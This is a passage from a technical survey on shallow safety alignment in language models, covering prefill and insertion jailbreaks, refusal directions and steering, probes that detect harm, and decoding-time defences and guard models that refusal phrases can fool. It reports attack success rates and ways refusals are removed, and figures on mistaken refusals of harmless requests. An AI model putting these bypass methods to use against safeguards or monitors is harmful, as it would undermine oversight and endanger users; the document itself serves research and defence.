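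The more general claim, that inserted text can redirect an answer, holds for any model that predicts each token from the text before it, so it gives no reason to expect one position to be more vulnerable than another. The shallow account led to more specific predictions, for example that constraining the first five tokens would preserve most refusals during fine-tuning, and experiments supported them. Position also matters again after a model has been trained on insertions. In Gemma, after this training, inserting 100 harmful tokens succeeded 29.2% of the time at the start of the answer and 6.6% of the time inside a refusal.

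Two experiments would help to separate the accounts. One would give the same insertions to a base model, to check whether the aligned model behaves like a base model at that point in the answer. The other would insert only one to five harmful tokens. If position matters, very short insertions late in an answer should work nearly as well as long ones, because the model has little tendency to refuse there. If the model first needs enough harmful text to establish a direction, very short insertions should mostly fail. The paper reports that ten tokens can be enough to redirect an answer, but that is longer than the opening described by the shallow account.

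The idea that safety has to hold throughout an answer is also older than these two papers. In a 2025 conference presentation, Li and Kim of North Carolina State University argued that current aligned models cannot maintain safety at each step of generation. They also argued that training on answers that start harmfully and then refuse works poorly when harmful content appears in the middle or at the end. In a 2026 news release from NC State, Li called for models that keep re-evaluating, as they write, whether they are heading in a safe direction. This treats safety as a decision the model can revise at any point, rather than as a matter of depth.

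### Who could insert the text

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can insert text into the middle of an answer, since this takes the same access as supplying its opening. Against an ordinary chat model, an attacker would gain nothing by adding a refusal first, because simply supplying a harmful opening works just as well. Insertion helps only against a model that has learned to recover from harmful openings, or against software that forces every risky answer to begin with a refusal.

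Hosted models differ in whether they accept text written on the model's behalf. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found 22 models that accepted it on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Anthropic's newer models do not accept supplied openings, so customers cannot use this form of the insertion test on them.

Many services have the customer's software resend the whole conversation with each new message, so a customer may still be able to alter the model's completed answers. The model then starts a new answer instead of continuing one mid-sentence, so it can again open with a refusal. The insertion test does not cover this case.

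According to *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, the reasoning attached to an answer from its newest models is valid only if everything before it is unchanged. If an earlier part of the conversation has been changed, the service returns an error or drops the reasoning. The page does not present this as a safety measure, and customers can still send an edited conversation without the reasoning.

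Some newer models also do not always continue in line with inserted text. Wang and colleagues asked models harmless questions about preferences, such as whether they would choose independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the option each model normally rejects. When the text appeared as the model's own reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In these cases, it often did not identify the text as someone else's when asked. Preferences about games are very different from dangerous requests, but the result suggests that some current models have a weaker tendency to continue consistently than Llama-2.

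### Whether a model turns harmful unaided

Without an attacker, the model has to write the harmful turn itself. The chance of a harmful answer after a refusal has begun is then a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{turn}) \times P(\text{continue} \mid \text{turn})$$

The insertion test adds a harmful turn to an answer that began safely, then measures how often the model continues with harmful content. Even if it does so 80% of the time, the risk is small when the model almost never makes such a turn on its own.

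Kazdan and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answers to 300 harmful requests with a refusal, and 11 of the answers (3.67%) still became harmful. When they forced it to begin without a refusal, 87% did. The 3.67% rate may be lower in normal use, because the model refused only about 91% of the requests on its own, and the test forced it to begin with a refusal on the rest too. In the earlier test by Qi and colleagues, none of the aligned models' answers became harmful when the researchers supplied a refusal as the opening.

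When nobody interferes with a model that has had ordinary safety training, the opening of its answer is still a good guide to the rest. But after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, the same Llama model gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests even when it had to begin with a refusal. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) had described a similar effect in some fine-tuned models, which could start a refusal in the right tone but struggled to finish it without producing unsafe content.

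## What the model represents when it refuses

A model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer from the prompt alone, so the large difference between aligned and base models at that token must come from how they process the prompt. Researchers who examined this internal computation found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

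A transformer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and every layer updates it. The hidden state of the prompt's last token after the last layer determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the hidden states contain that distinction in an easily readable form.

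A direction is a pattern of change across all these numbers. The usual way to find one is to average the hidden states for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless requests, and scale the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, scaled to length 1, would be (1, 0), so only the first number would matter. A new request with the state (3, 2) would score 3, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 4 than to the harmless average's score of 1.

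A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. Adding the vector is called steering. Researchers compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### One refusal direction or several

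*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction that strongly controlled refusal in each model it studied. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it mostly stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

Subtracting two averages always gives exactly one direction, however, so this method cannot show how many directions can produce refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who searched with gradients instead. They found cones of directions, meaning that many mixtures of a few basic directions can each produce refusal.

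The number of directions needed to describe refusal may depend on what the model is refusing. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), one direction is enough for refusals of harmful requests, while mistaken refusals of harmless ones vary with the task and involve more dimensions. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for a single direction that predicts whether a model refuses. In Qwen models, no single direction scored above 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a probe using the full hidden state scored about 0.85. One direction was enough in another small model, SmolLM2.

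Refusal representations do not depend on attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from earlier tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention. A single rotation mapped a transformer's refusal representation into Falcon-Mamba's hidden states, where it still controlled refusal.

### Representing harm without refusing

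A direction that controls refusal does not necessarily represent harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Hidden states at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, a few fixed tokens later, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

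In a further test, the model was asked whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible replies. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by directly producing words that express refusal. If so, safety training may partly teach a model to say certain words after certain prompts, which would fit the shallow account well.

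The two directions also have a low cosine similarity. Zhao and colleagues report about 0.1 in Llama-2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found 0.16 in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. But low similarity can be misleading. Kwon withdrew a claim, based on a similarity of about 0.1, that refusal depended on something separate from harm. The test set contained many harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the model's mistaken refusals of these had made the two directions look less alike. When harm and alarming words were varied separately, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without such words. The question about harm is therefore better evidence for a separate representation than the cosine similarity.

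*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers. The late separation also appeared in hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so it does not come only from comparing two different positions in the prompt.

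This helps explain why different attacks work. Chua and colleagues measured both signals at the end of the prompt for three attacks that change only the request. An attack that gives the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewording the request did the opposite, and hiding it in code lowered both. Once the model was writing a harmful answer, both signals were strong again for the persona and rewording attacks, but too late to change the answer. They stayed fairly weak for the code attack.

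A model can give an unsafe answer because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes unsafe answers in languages with little training data to the second cause.

### The tokens just before the answer

Chat software surrounds each message with fixed text called a chat template. The part after the user's request marks the start of the model's turn. Its tokens are the same in every conversation, but their hidden states can carry information about the request because the model processes them after reading it.

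Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the template region in six aligned models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. When a request was harmful, many attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, gave more weight to the template and less to the request.

In one experiment, researchers replaced a model's internal values for a harmful request with the corresponding values from a harmless one, then used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to comply. Replacing the values at template tokens in a small number of attention heads greatly increased predicted compliance. In most models, replacing the values at the request's own tokens had much less effect.

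Leong and colleagues conclude that safety decisions rely too heavily on the template. The experiment does not show that the models ignored the request, because when the researchers replaced the values at the request's tokens, the template tokens still held information already gathered from the harmful request. It would be natural for a model to collect what it needs at the template tokens, since the answer starts right after them. The weakness is that safety then depends on a few positions, and successful attacks lowered the harm signal at all of them.

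A probe trained on template tokens also worked on the first 50 tokens of answers if it used a middle layer. Leong and colleagues used it to detect harmful text as the model wrote and then steer the model towards refusal. This reduced the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewords the request from 56.6% to 16.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 94.3% to 11.9% for Gemma-2-9b-it. The model's internal representation of harm was thus still useful after the answer had begun, as *Any-Depth Alignment* also found.

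### What a supplied opening changes

Supplying the opening of a model's answer cannot change the hidden states of the prompt, because a transformer computes them without access to later tokens. Kwon used this fact to study how such an opening overrides an unchanged harm signal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average score of 0.975 on the harm probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

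Kwon then added the harmfulness direction back at different points in the answer. Adding it over the supplied opening and about the first seven tokens the model wrote restored refusal for 42% of requests. Adding it only over the later tokens restored refusal for 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only where the model starts writing restored refusal for 9%. The test covered just 18 newly written tokens, so even the later tokens would be early in a full-length answer.

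Transferring the average difference between the model's hidden states when it refuses and when it complies restored refusal for 74% of new requests. This worked better than using the single harmfulness direction, and a random change of the same size restored refusal for none of them. The decision to refuse therefore seems to be encoded in many dimensions of the hidden state, over only a short stretch of tokens.

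Kwon blocked attention from the first newly generated tokens to the supplied opening. The aligned Qwen model then refused 24% of requests instead of 3%. The most informative test used the base version, which had no safety training. The same change reduced its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model behaved similarly.

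The supplied opening therefore works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism. This is more direct evidence for autoregressive consistency than next-token probabilities alone. Safety training still had some effect, since the aligned model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

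### When a probe on the last token misses harm

If harm is visible in a model's hidden states, a probe could in principle catch requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. Probes commonly read only the last token of the prompt, and *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows that this can miss a lot.

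Doda trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on new harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template (text wrapped around a request to make the model comply).

| Share of requests that the probe flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
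| Harmless requests | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The harmless requests all sounded dangerous. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more of these harmless requests. Making the probe 16 times wider raised detection to 78.0% for Llama, hardly changed it for Mistral, and lowered it to 55.7% for OLMo3.

In many of the missed cases, Doda could locate the original request inside the template, and the probe always detected harm there. This is weak evidence, because the same probe gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless request. A second detector, based on how the hidden states changed over the user's message, provides stronger evidence. It caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed and wrongly flagged only 9.5% of harmless requests. Information about harm was present in the prompt but hard to detect at its last token, where the model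 also forms the start of its answer.

### Transplanting aligned weights

Hidden states show what a model computes, but not which weights safety training changed to make it refuse. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from aligned models into unaligned models with the same architecture. They compared attention weights with the weights of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token's hidden state separately.

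The researchers' larger test used the aligned model RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it came from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They chose 100 harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the original model answered. They chose 100 harmless requests in a similar way to study mistaken refusals.

| Weights copied from the aligned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
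|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Both, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Copying MLP weights also transferred more refusals than copying attention weights in the second pair of models. But the MLPs in the DeepSeek model contain about seven times as many weights as the attention parts, so some of the gap may reflect how much the researchers copied. Neither part alone matched the fully aligned model, which refused all 100 harmful requests.

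Zong and colleagues also added MLP layers in blocks of four, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8–11 were chosen first in all six main searches. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, but layers 8–11 alone restored only 13 of 100 refusals, and the next-best block restored 11. The second half of the network, which does not include layers 8–11, transferred more refusals than the first half. Some parts matter more than others, but refusal here depended on many of them working together.

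These results are compatible with those of Leong and colleagues, who found a few important attention heads. Attention may carry harm-related information to the template tokens largely as it did before safety training, while changes to the MLPs may turn that information into a refusal. Neither study tested this combined explanation.

### Three ways of training a model to refuse

The internal pattern also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason about safety first, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, does not compare the model with a copy of its starting point.

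The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with several kinds of attack. The last column gives the share of dangerous-sounding but harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
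| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
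| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection against disguised requests in all three models, but it was not trained on the same data as the supervised methods. They used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 everyday instructions, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs built from the safety data. That difference may account for some of ORPO's advantage and some of its mistaken refusals.

Ordinary supervised training and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction built up gradually across the layers with reasoning-based training, while with the other two methods it peaked in the middle-to-late layers.

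Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between three goals: spreading refusal over many components, keeping it separate from the model's general abilities, and making it correctable with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three. Steering the supervised Llama model, for example, reduced its accuracy on 200 knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero at the strongest setting. Gemma's accuracy stayed roughly stable under steering, but changing a single attention head did little to make the supervised version safer. They observed the trade-off in nine trained models and have not proven that it is unavoidable.

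### Three meanings of "shallow"

Refusal can be shallow because it depends on a few token positions, because it depends on a few internal components, or because further training easily removes it. These properties sometimes occur together, but one does not imply another.

In the template findings, a few attention heads at a few token positions strongly affected whether the model would comply. Kwon found that the important stretch of the answer was short, but that no small set of components or single direction controlled the decision in Qwen.

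Spreading refusal over many components does not make it robust either. In Gemma, both ordinary supervised training and ORPO spread their effects fairly evenly over the components Nguyen and colleagues tested, but disguised requests succeeded 44.2% of the time against one of the resulting models and 3.4% against the other. Park and Kim also found that closeness to refusal directions did not predict how well a model withstood inserted text.

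Qi and colleagues preserved most refusals by constraining the first five tokens during fine-tuning, which shows that token depth and resistance to fine-tuning are connected. But the model they trained to recover from harmful openings was still not hard to retrain, even though its refusals depended less on the first few tokens.

Zong and colleagues suggest that refusal is easy to remove because it is concentrated in a small share of the weights, but they did not fine-tune their hybrid models to test this. Chua and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from HARC, a training method that strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals together, both in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0% to 9.2%, and mistaken refusals on one test from 10.9% to 3.5%. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough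 to undo this protection. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the change was, which also preserved the model's other abilities.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their representation of harm. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that such models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

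## Defences that act during generation

If a model can represent harm and still fail to refuse, one option is to change the software that runs it instead of its weights. That software picks each token from the model's probabilities, so it can favour refusals. It can also read the hidden states or the text as the model writes the answer, and stop generation if the answer becomes harmful.

### Favouring refusals in the first two tokens

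Attacks rarely make a refusal impossible. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that words such as "Sorry" were still among the most likely first tokens of models under attack, even when "Sure" was far more likely. Their method raises the probability of such words at the first two positions, then lets the model generate the rest as usual.

The method needs a second copy of the model, which they call the expert. They collected the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and used them to train the copy with LoRA. For each of the first two tokens, both models compute their probabilities. The method keeps at least five tokens that rank high in both models and gives each token $x$ the score

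$$p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\big)$$

before rescaling the scores to add up to one. With $\alpha$ = 1, the score would be the expert's own probability. Xu and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 3, which goes well beyond the expert. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.3. The expert alone would still begin with "Sure", but the scores are 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.7 for "I". For a harmless request, the two models mostly agree, so the scores stay close to the original probabilities.

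Averaged over six attacks, the method lowered the attack success rate from 83% to 4% for Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, and from 10% to 1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Any answer without a refusal phrase was counted as harmful, which favours a method that promotes such phrases, but the harm scores assigned by GPT-4 also fell. Generation took 3% longer per token for Llama and 7% longer for Vicuna. On a ten-point test of conversation quality, Llama's score fell from 6.38 to 6.07 and Vicuna's from 6.70 to 6.63.

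In tests on Vicuna, applying the method to more than two tokens made little further difference, as one would expect if the opening of an answer largely determines the rest. Wang, Zhu and Cheng's *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* instead uses a small model that is already safe to guide a larger one, which also speeds up generation.

### Forcing a single token

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that doesn't use the expert in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They had each model refuse 36 harmful requests twice and recorded the first token of each refusal, which they call the safety trigger token. It was always "I" for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and "I" in 87.5% of cases for Llama-2. The software then draws the first token of every answer from the recorded tokens, even for harmless requests, and the model writes the rest.

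Starting the answer with "I" is enough because it rules out openings like "Sure", which many attacks are designed to produce. "I" can still begin an offer of help as easily as a refusal, so the protection depends on what the model has learned about the second token, which determines whether the answer continues as "I cannot" or "I can".

The table shows success rates averaged over eight attacks, again based on refusal phrases. Two people also read 50 supposedly harmless answers per model and found no harmful continuations.

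| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.8% | 29.3% | 15.0% |

SafeDecoding did much worse on Qwen than on the older models. On Gemma-2-9B, it often ended the answer before the model had written anything. The single-token defence was weakest against an attack that hides the request inside another task. This attack still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna, 38% on Qwen and 40% on Gemma. If the model does not treat the request as harmful, it can still comply after starting its answer with "I".

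The method adds about 2% to generation time. It barely affects mathematics, but Qwen's score on a programming test fell from 72.0% to 63.4% and Gemma's from 58.5% to 51.8%, even after software had removed the unwanted introductions. Gu and colleagues call this loss extremely marginal, which is hard to accept for drops of about nine and seven points. Gemma also refused 20.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 12.0%. On Llama-2, forcing four tokens instead of one made answers about 3% safer, but the loss in quality rose from 1.5% to 23.5%.

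### When the opening is out of reach

Neither paper tested its method against supplied openings. The methods probably offer little protection against them, because both choose the first tokens of the answer, and a supplied opening has already filled those positions.

Applying the methods to the first token that the model writes itself would probably not help much. The SafeDecoding expert was trained only on refusals that begin at the first word, so in the middle of a harmful answer it should behave much like the original model, and SafeDecoding would have little difference between the two to amplify. A forced "I" in the middle of harmful instructions could become part of the next sentence.

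The methods also cannot correct an answer that begins safely and turns harmful later. Xu and colleagues call such answers rare, but count 31 in 250 responses, about 12%.

### Putting the assistant header back

*Any-Depth Alignment*, a preprint from October 2025 that ICLR published in 2026, makes the protection at the start of an answer available later in the answer. The assistant header, which marks the start of the model's turn in the chat template, normally appears once, just before the answer. The method inserts it again partway through, which returns the model to the point where it would begin an answer, but with the text so far in its context.

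In the first variant, called rethinking, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise the software discards them, and the model continues the original answer where it left off. This variant needs no training.

The second variant runs the model on the inserted header without generating any text after it, reads the hidden state of one header token in a middle layer, and stops the answer if a linear probe classifies that state as harmful.

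To train and compare probes, the researchers collected about 600,000 hidden states at 25-token intervals along harmful and harmless answers. Probes on header tokens were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family, clearly better than probes on the answer's latest token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the end of the prompt. Further into the answer, the conversations became easier to distinguish by the header's hidden states but harder to distinguish by those of the latest answer token.

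The paper attributes this to refusal training always taking place right after the header, which teaches the model to gather the information it needs for deciding whether to refuse there. A header placed partway through an answer can also draw on the harmful text already written, not only on the request, which an attacker may have disguised. An ordinary answer token's hidden state also varies with grammar and topic, because the token mainly has to help predict the next word.

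### Results by depth and attack

The depth tests gave each model between a few dozen and 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer written by a fine-tuned GPT model. Given 500 tokens of an answer to a HEx-PHI request, Gemma-2-9B refused in 1.3% of cases. A version trained on recovery examples refused in 47.0%, rethinking raised the rate to 79.2%, and the probe stopped 99.7%. The probe's rate stayed near 100% at every depth and in every model tested, although its training data covered only the first 500 tokens of each answer.

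These results may somewhat overstate how well the probe works, because the same fine-tuned GPT model also wrote the harmful answers in the probe's training data. The probe could have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harm. Attacks that change only the request are a better test, since the attacked model then writes its own answer. The next table shows the average success rate of four such attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens. The last two rows show guard models, which are separate models that classify a conversation as safe or harmful.

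| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Rethinking | 4.5% | 7.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| Probe | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe worked well on answers that the models wrote themselves, so it must detect more than one model's style. The paper's headline figure of less than 3% is an average for AdvBench, but on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, the probe let through 3.5% to 8.0%, depending on the model. Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, did better than the probe on every model except Llama-2 in the AdvBench test.

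The probe's advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and needs less computation. On Gemma, it stopped 0.4% of harmless answers to dangerous-sounding requests, compared with 6.2% for rethinking and 8.6% for Granite Guardian. On seven sets of ordinary questions, its false alarm rate never exceeded 1.8%.

A check with the probe takes about as long as generating one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the work. Rethinking at the same interval could add up to 80%, because each check may require generating 20 tokens. A guard model of similar size takes nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token answer, while the probe takes about 25 milliseconds.

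### Recognising harm without acting on it

The rethinking results support the view that a model can still recognise harm late in an answer without acting on it. Inserting a few template tokens turns most continuations into refusals, even though the weights and the harmful text stay the same. After 100 harmful tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases. When the researchers imitated the header by adding a new turn, it refused in at least 90% of cases at every tested depth.

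When asked whether the preceding 500 tokens of its answer were harmful, Gemma flagged 95.0% of the HEx-PHI cases, but it almost never refused when left to continue the same kind of text.

The paper also reports that, in one harmful answer from Gemma-2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive during the harmful text and became active at the inserted header. This is only one example, and the tool used to find the features came from the base version of the model, but it suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact but not in use while the model is producing harmful text.

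However, the header both restores the usual cue for deciding whether to refuse and interrupts a text that the model would otherwise tend to continue. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes. Both explanations fit shallow alignment, since the model refuses again once it is at the start of a new answer.

Some models recognise harm but still do not refuse when given this second chance. With Ministral, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time under rethinking but only 2.0% with the probe. The probe is weaker evidence about the model itself, because it was trained on labelled examples and may use information that the model does not use. Still, the gap is consistent with the earlier finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

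After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Gemma's probe still stopped more than 99% of answers that began with 100 supplied tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, it stopped about 90%. The probe was less reliable against attacks that changed only the request. One such attack succeeded 50% of the time after 500 steps of harmless fine-tuning.

### Following hidden states along the answer

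Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitor the hidden states of the answer's ordinary tokens, which *Any-Depth Alignment* found hard to separate. They first collect a model's hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each group $C$, they compute the average state $\mu_C$ and a matrix $\Sigma_C$ that describes how the states spread around it. The distance of a new state $h$ from the group is

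$$d_C(h) = (h - \mu_C)^\top \Sigma_C^{-1} (h - \mu_C)$$

and the risk score is $d_{\text{harmless}}(h) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h)$. Suppose a state were a single number, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless instructions, and 4 and 2 for harmful ones. A state of 1 would score 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, and a state of 3 would score 9 − 0.25 = 8.75.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the method averages them over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, and gives some weight to earlier scores. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. The software then prompts the model to judge whether the request and the partial answer are safe. If the model outputs "unsafe", the software ends the answer. If it outputs "safe", the score resets and generation continues.

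| Model | ASR without defence | ASR with TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

These are averages over twelve attacks, none of which supplies the opening of the answer. The same model writes the harmful answer and judges it, so these results are further evidence that a model can recognise harm it does not refuse.

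The judge also helps explain why Liu and colleagues got good results from tokens that worked poorly in *Any-Depth Alignment*. On Vicuna, the hidden-state score alone raised false refusals by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the full method. Ordinary tokens carry a signal of harm, but it is usable only after averaging and a check by the judge. The full method added 5.2 milliseconds per token.

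It stopped answers after 18 to 86 tokens on average, depending on the attack. *Any-Depth Alignment* can also let some harmful text through before a check. A service could keep such text from the user by holding back a short stretch of the answer until it passes a check.

### Guard models and refusal phrases

A guard model can read the request, the answer or both. It does not write the answer, so it has no harmful text of its own to continue. Liu and colleagues compared their method with guards that read only the request. One of these, Llama Guard 3, let through between 20% and 26% of attacks.

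Guards that read the answer can misclassify harmful answers that contain refusal phrases. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues inserted short refusal phrases into harmful answers and left everything else unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three phrases changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they inserted three sentences that did not express refusal. The table shows results for insertions at the start of the answer.

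| Guard model | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "harmless". Only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GuardReasoner's data are labelled "harmful". A guard can do well on such data by treating a refusal phrase as proof of safety. The two Nemotron guards were trained on a dataset that also includes other kinds of safe answers, such as explanations of a danger or offers of different help, and refusal phrases affected them barely more than the control sentences did. This comparison does not prove that the training data is the cause, because the guards also differ in other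 ways.

Four guards with undisclosed training data, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, changed their verdicts in 6% to 18% of cases. Within a family, smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

This effect resembles shallow alignment but has a different mechanism. A refusal phrase makes a generating model more likely to continue refusing, whereas in the guard test the harmful text is already written and the phrase changes only the verdict. The effect also occurs later in the answer. Across seven guards on a second test set, phrases at the start, middle and end of the answer changed 20.4%, 19.7% and 25.3% of verdicts, respectively.

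The two weaknesses have similar origins. Ordinary safety training includes few answers that begin harmfully and then refuse, and the guards' training data includes few that contain both a refusal and harmful content. Each model learns that refusal and harm do not occur together. In a combined defence, a guard may therefore wrongly pass an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies, as some did under SafeDecoding.

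Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the guards. They used examples of changed verdicts to find the attention heads and MLP neurons most involved, and switched those off. For phrases inserted at the start of the answer, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unmodified answers stayed about the same. The method also helped with phrases inserted in the middle and at the end, although the examples had them only at the start. GuardReasoner-1B improved least and still changed 11.7% of its verdicts.

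### Who can switch the defences off

Users who run a downloaded model themselves can leave out any of these defences, because the model works without them. SafeDecoding and the forced token are rules for choosing tokens, the header checks and TrajGuard are extra steps during generation, and a guard is a separate program. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this limitation and recommends its method for services where the operator controls the software.

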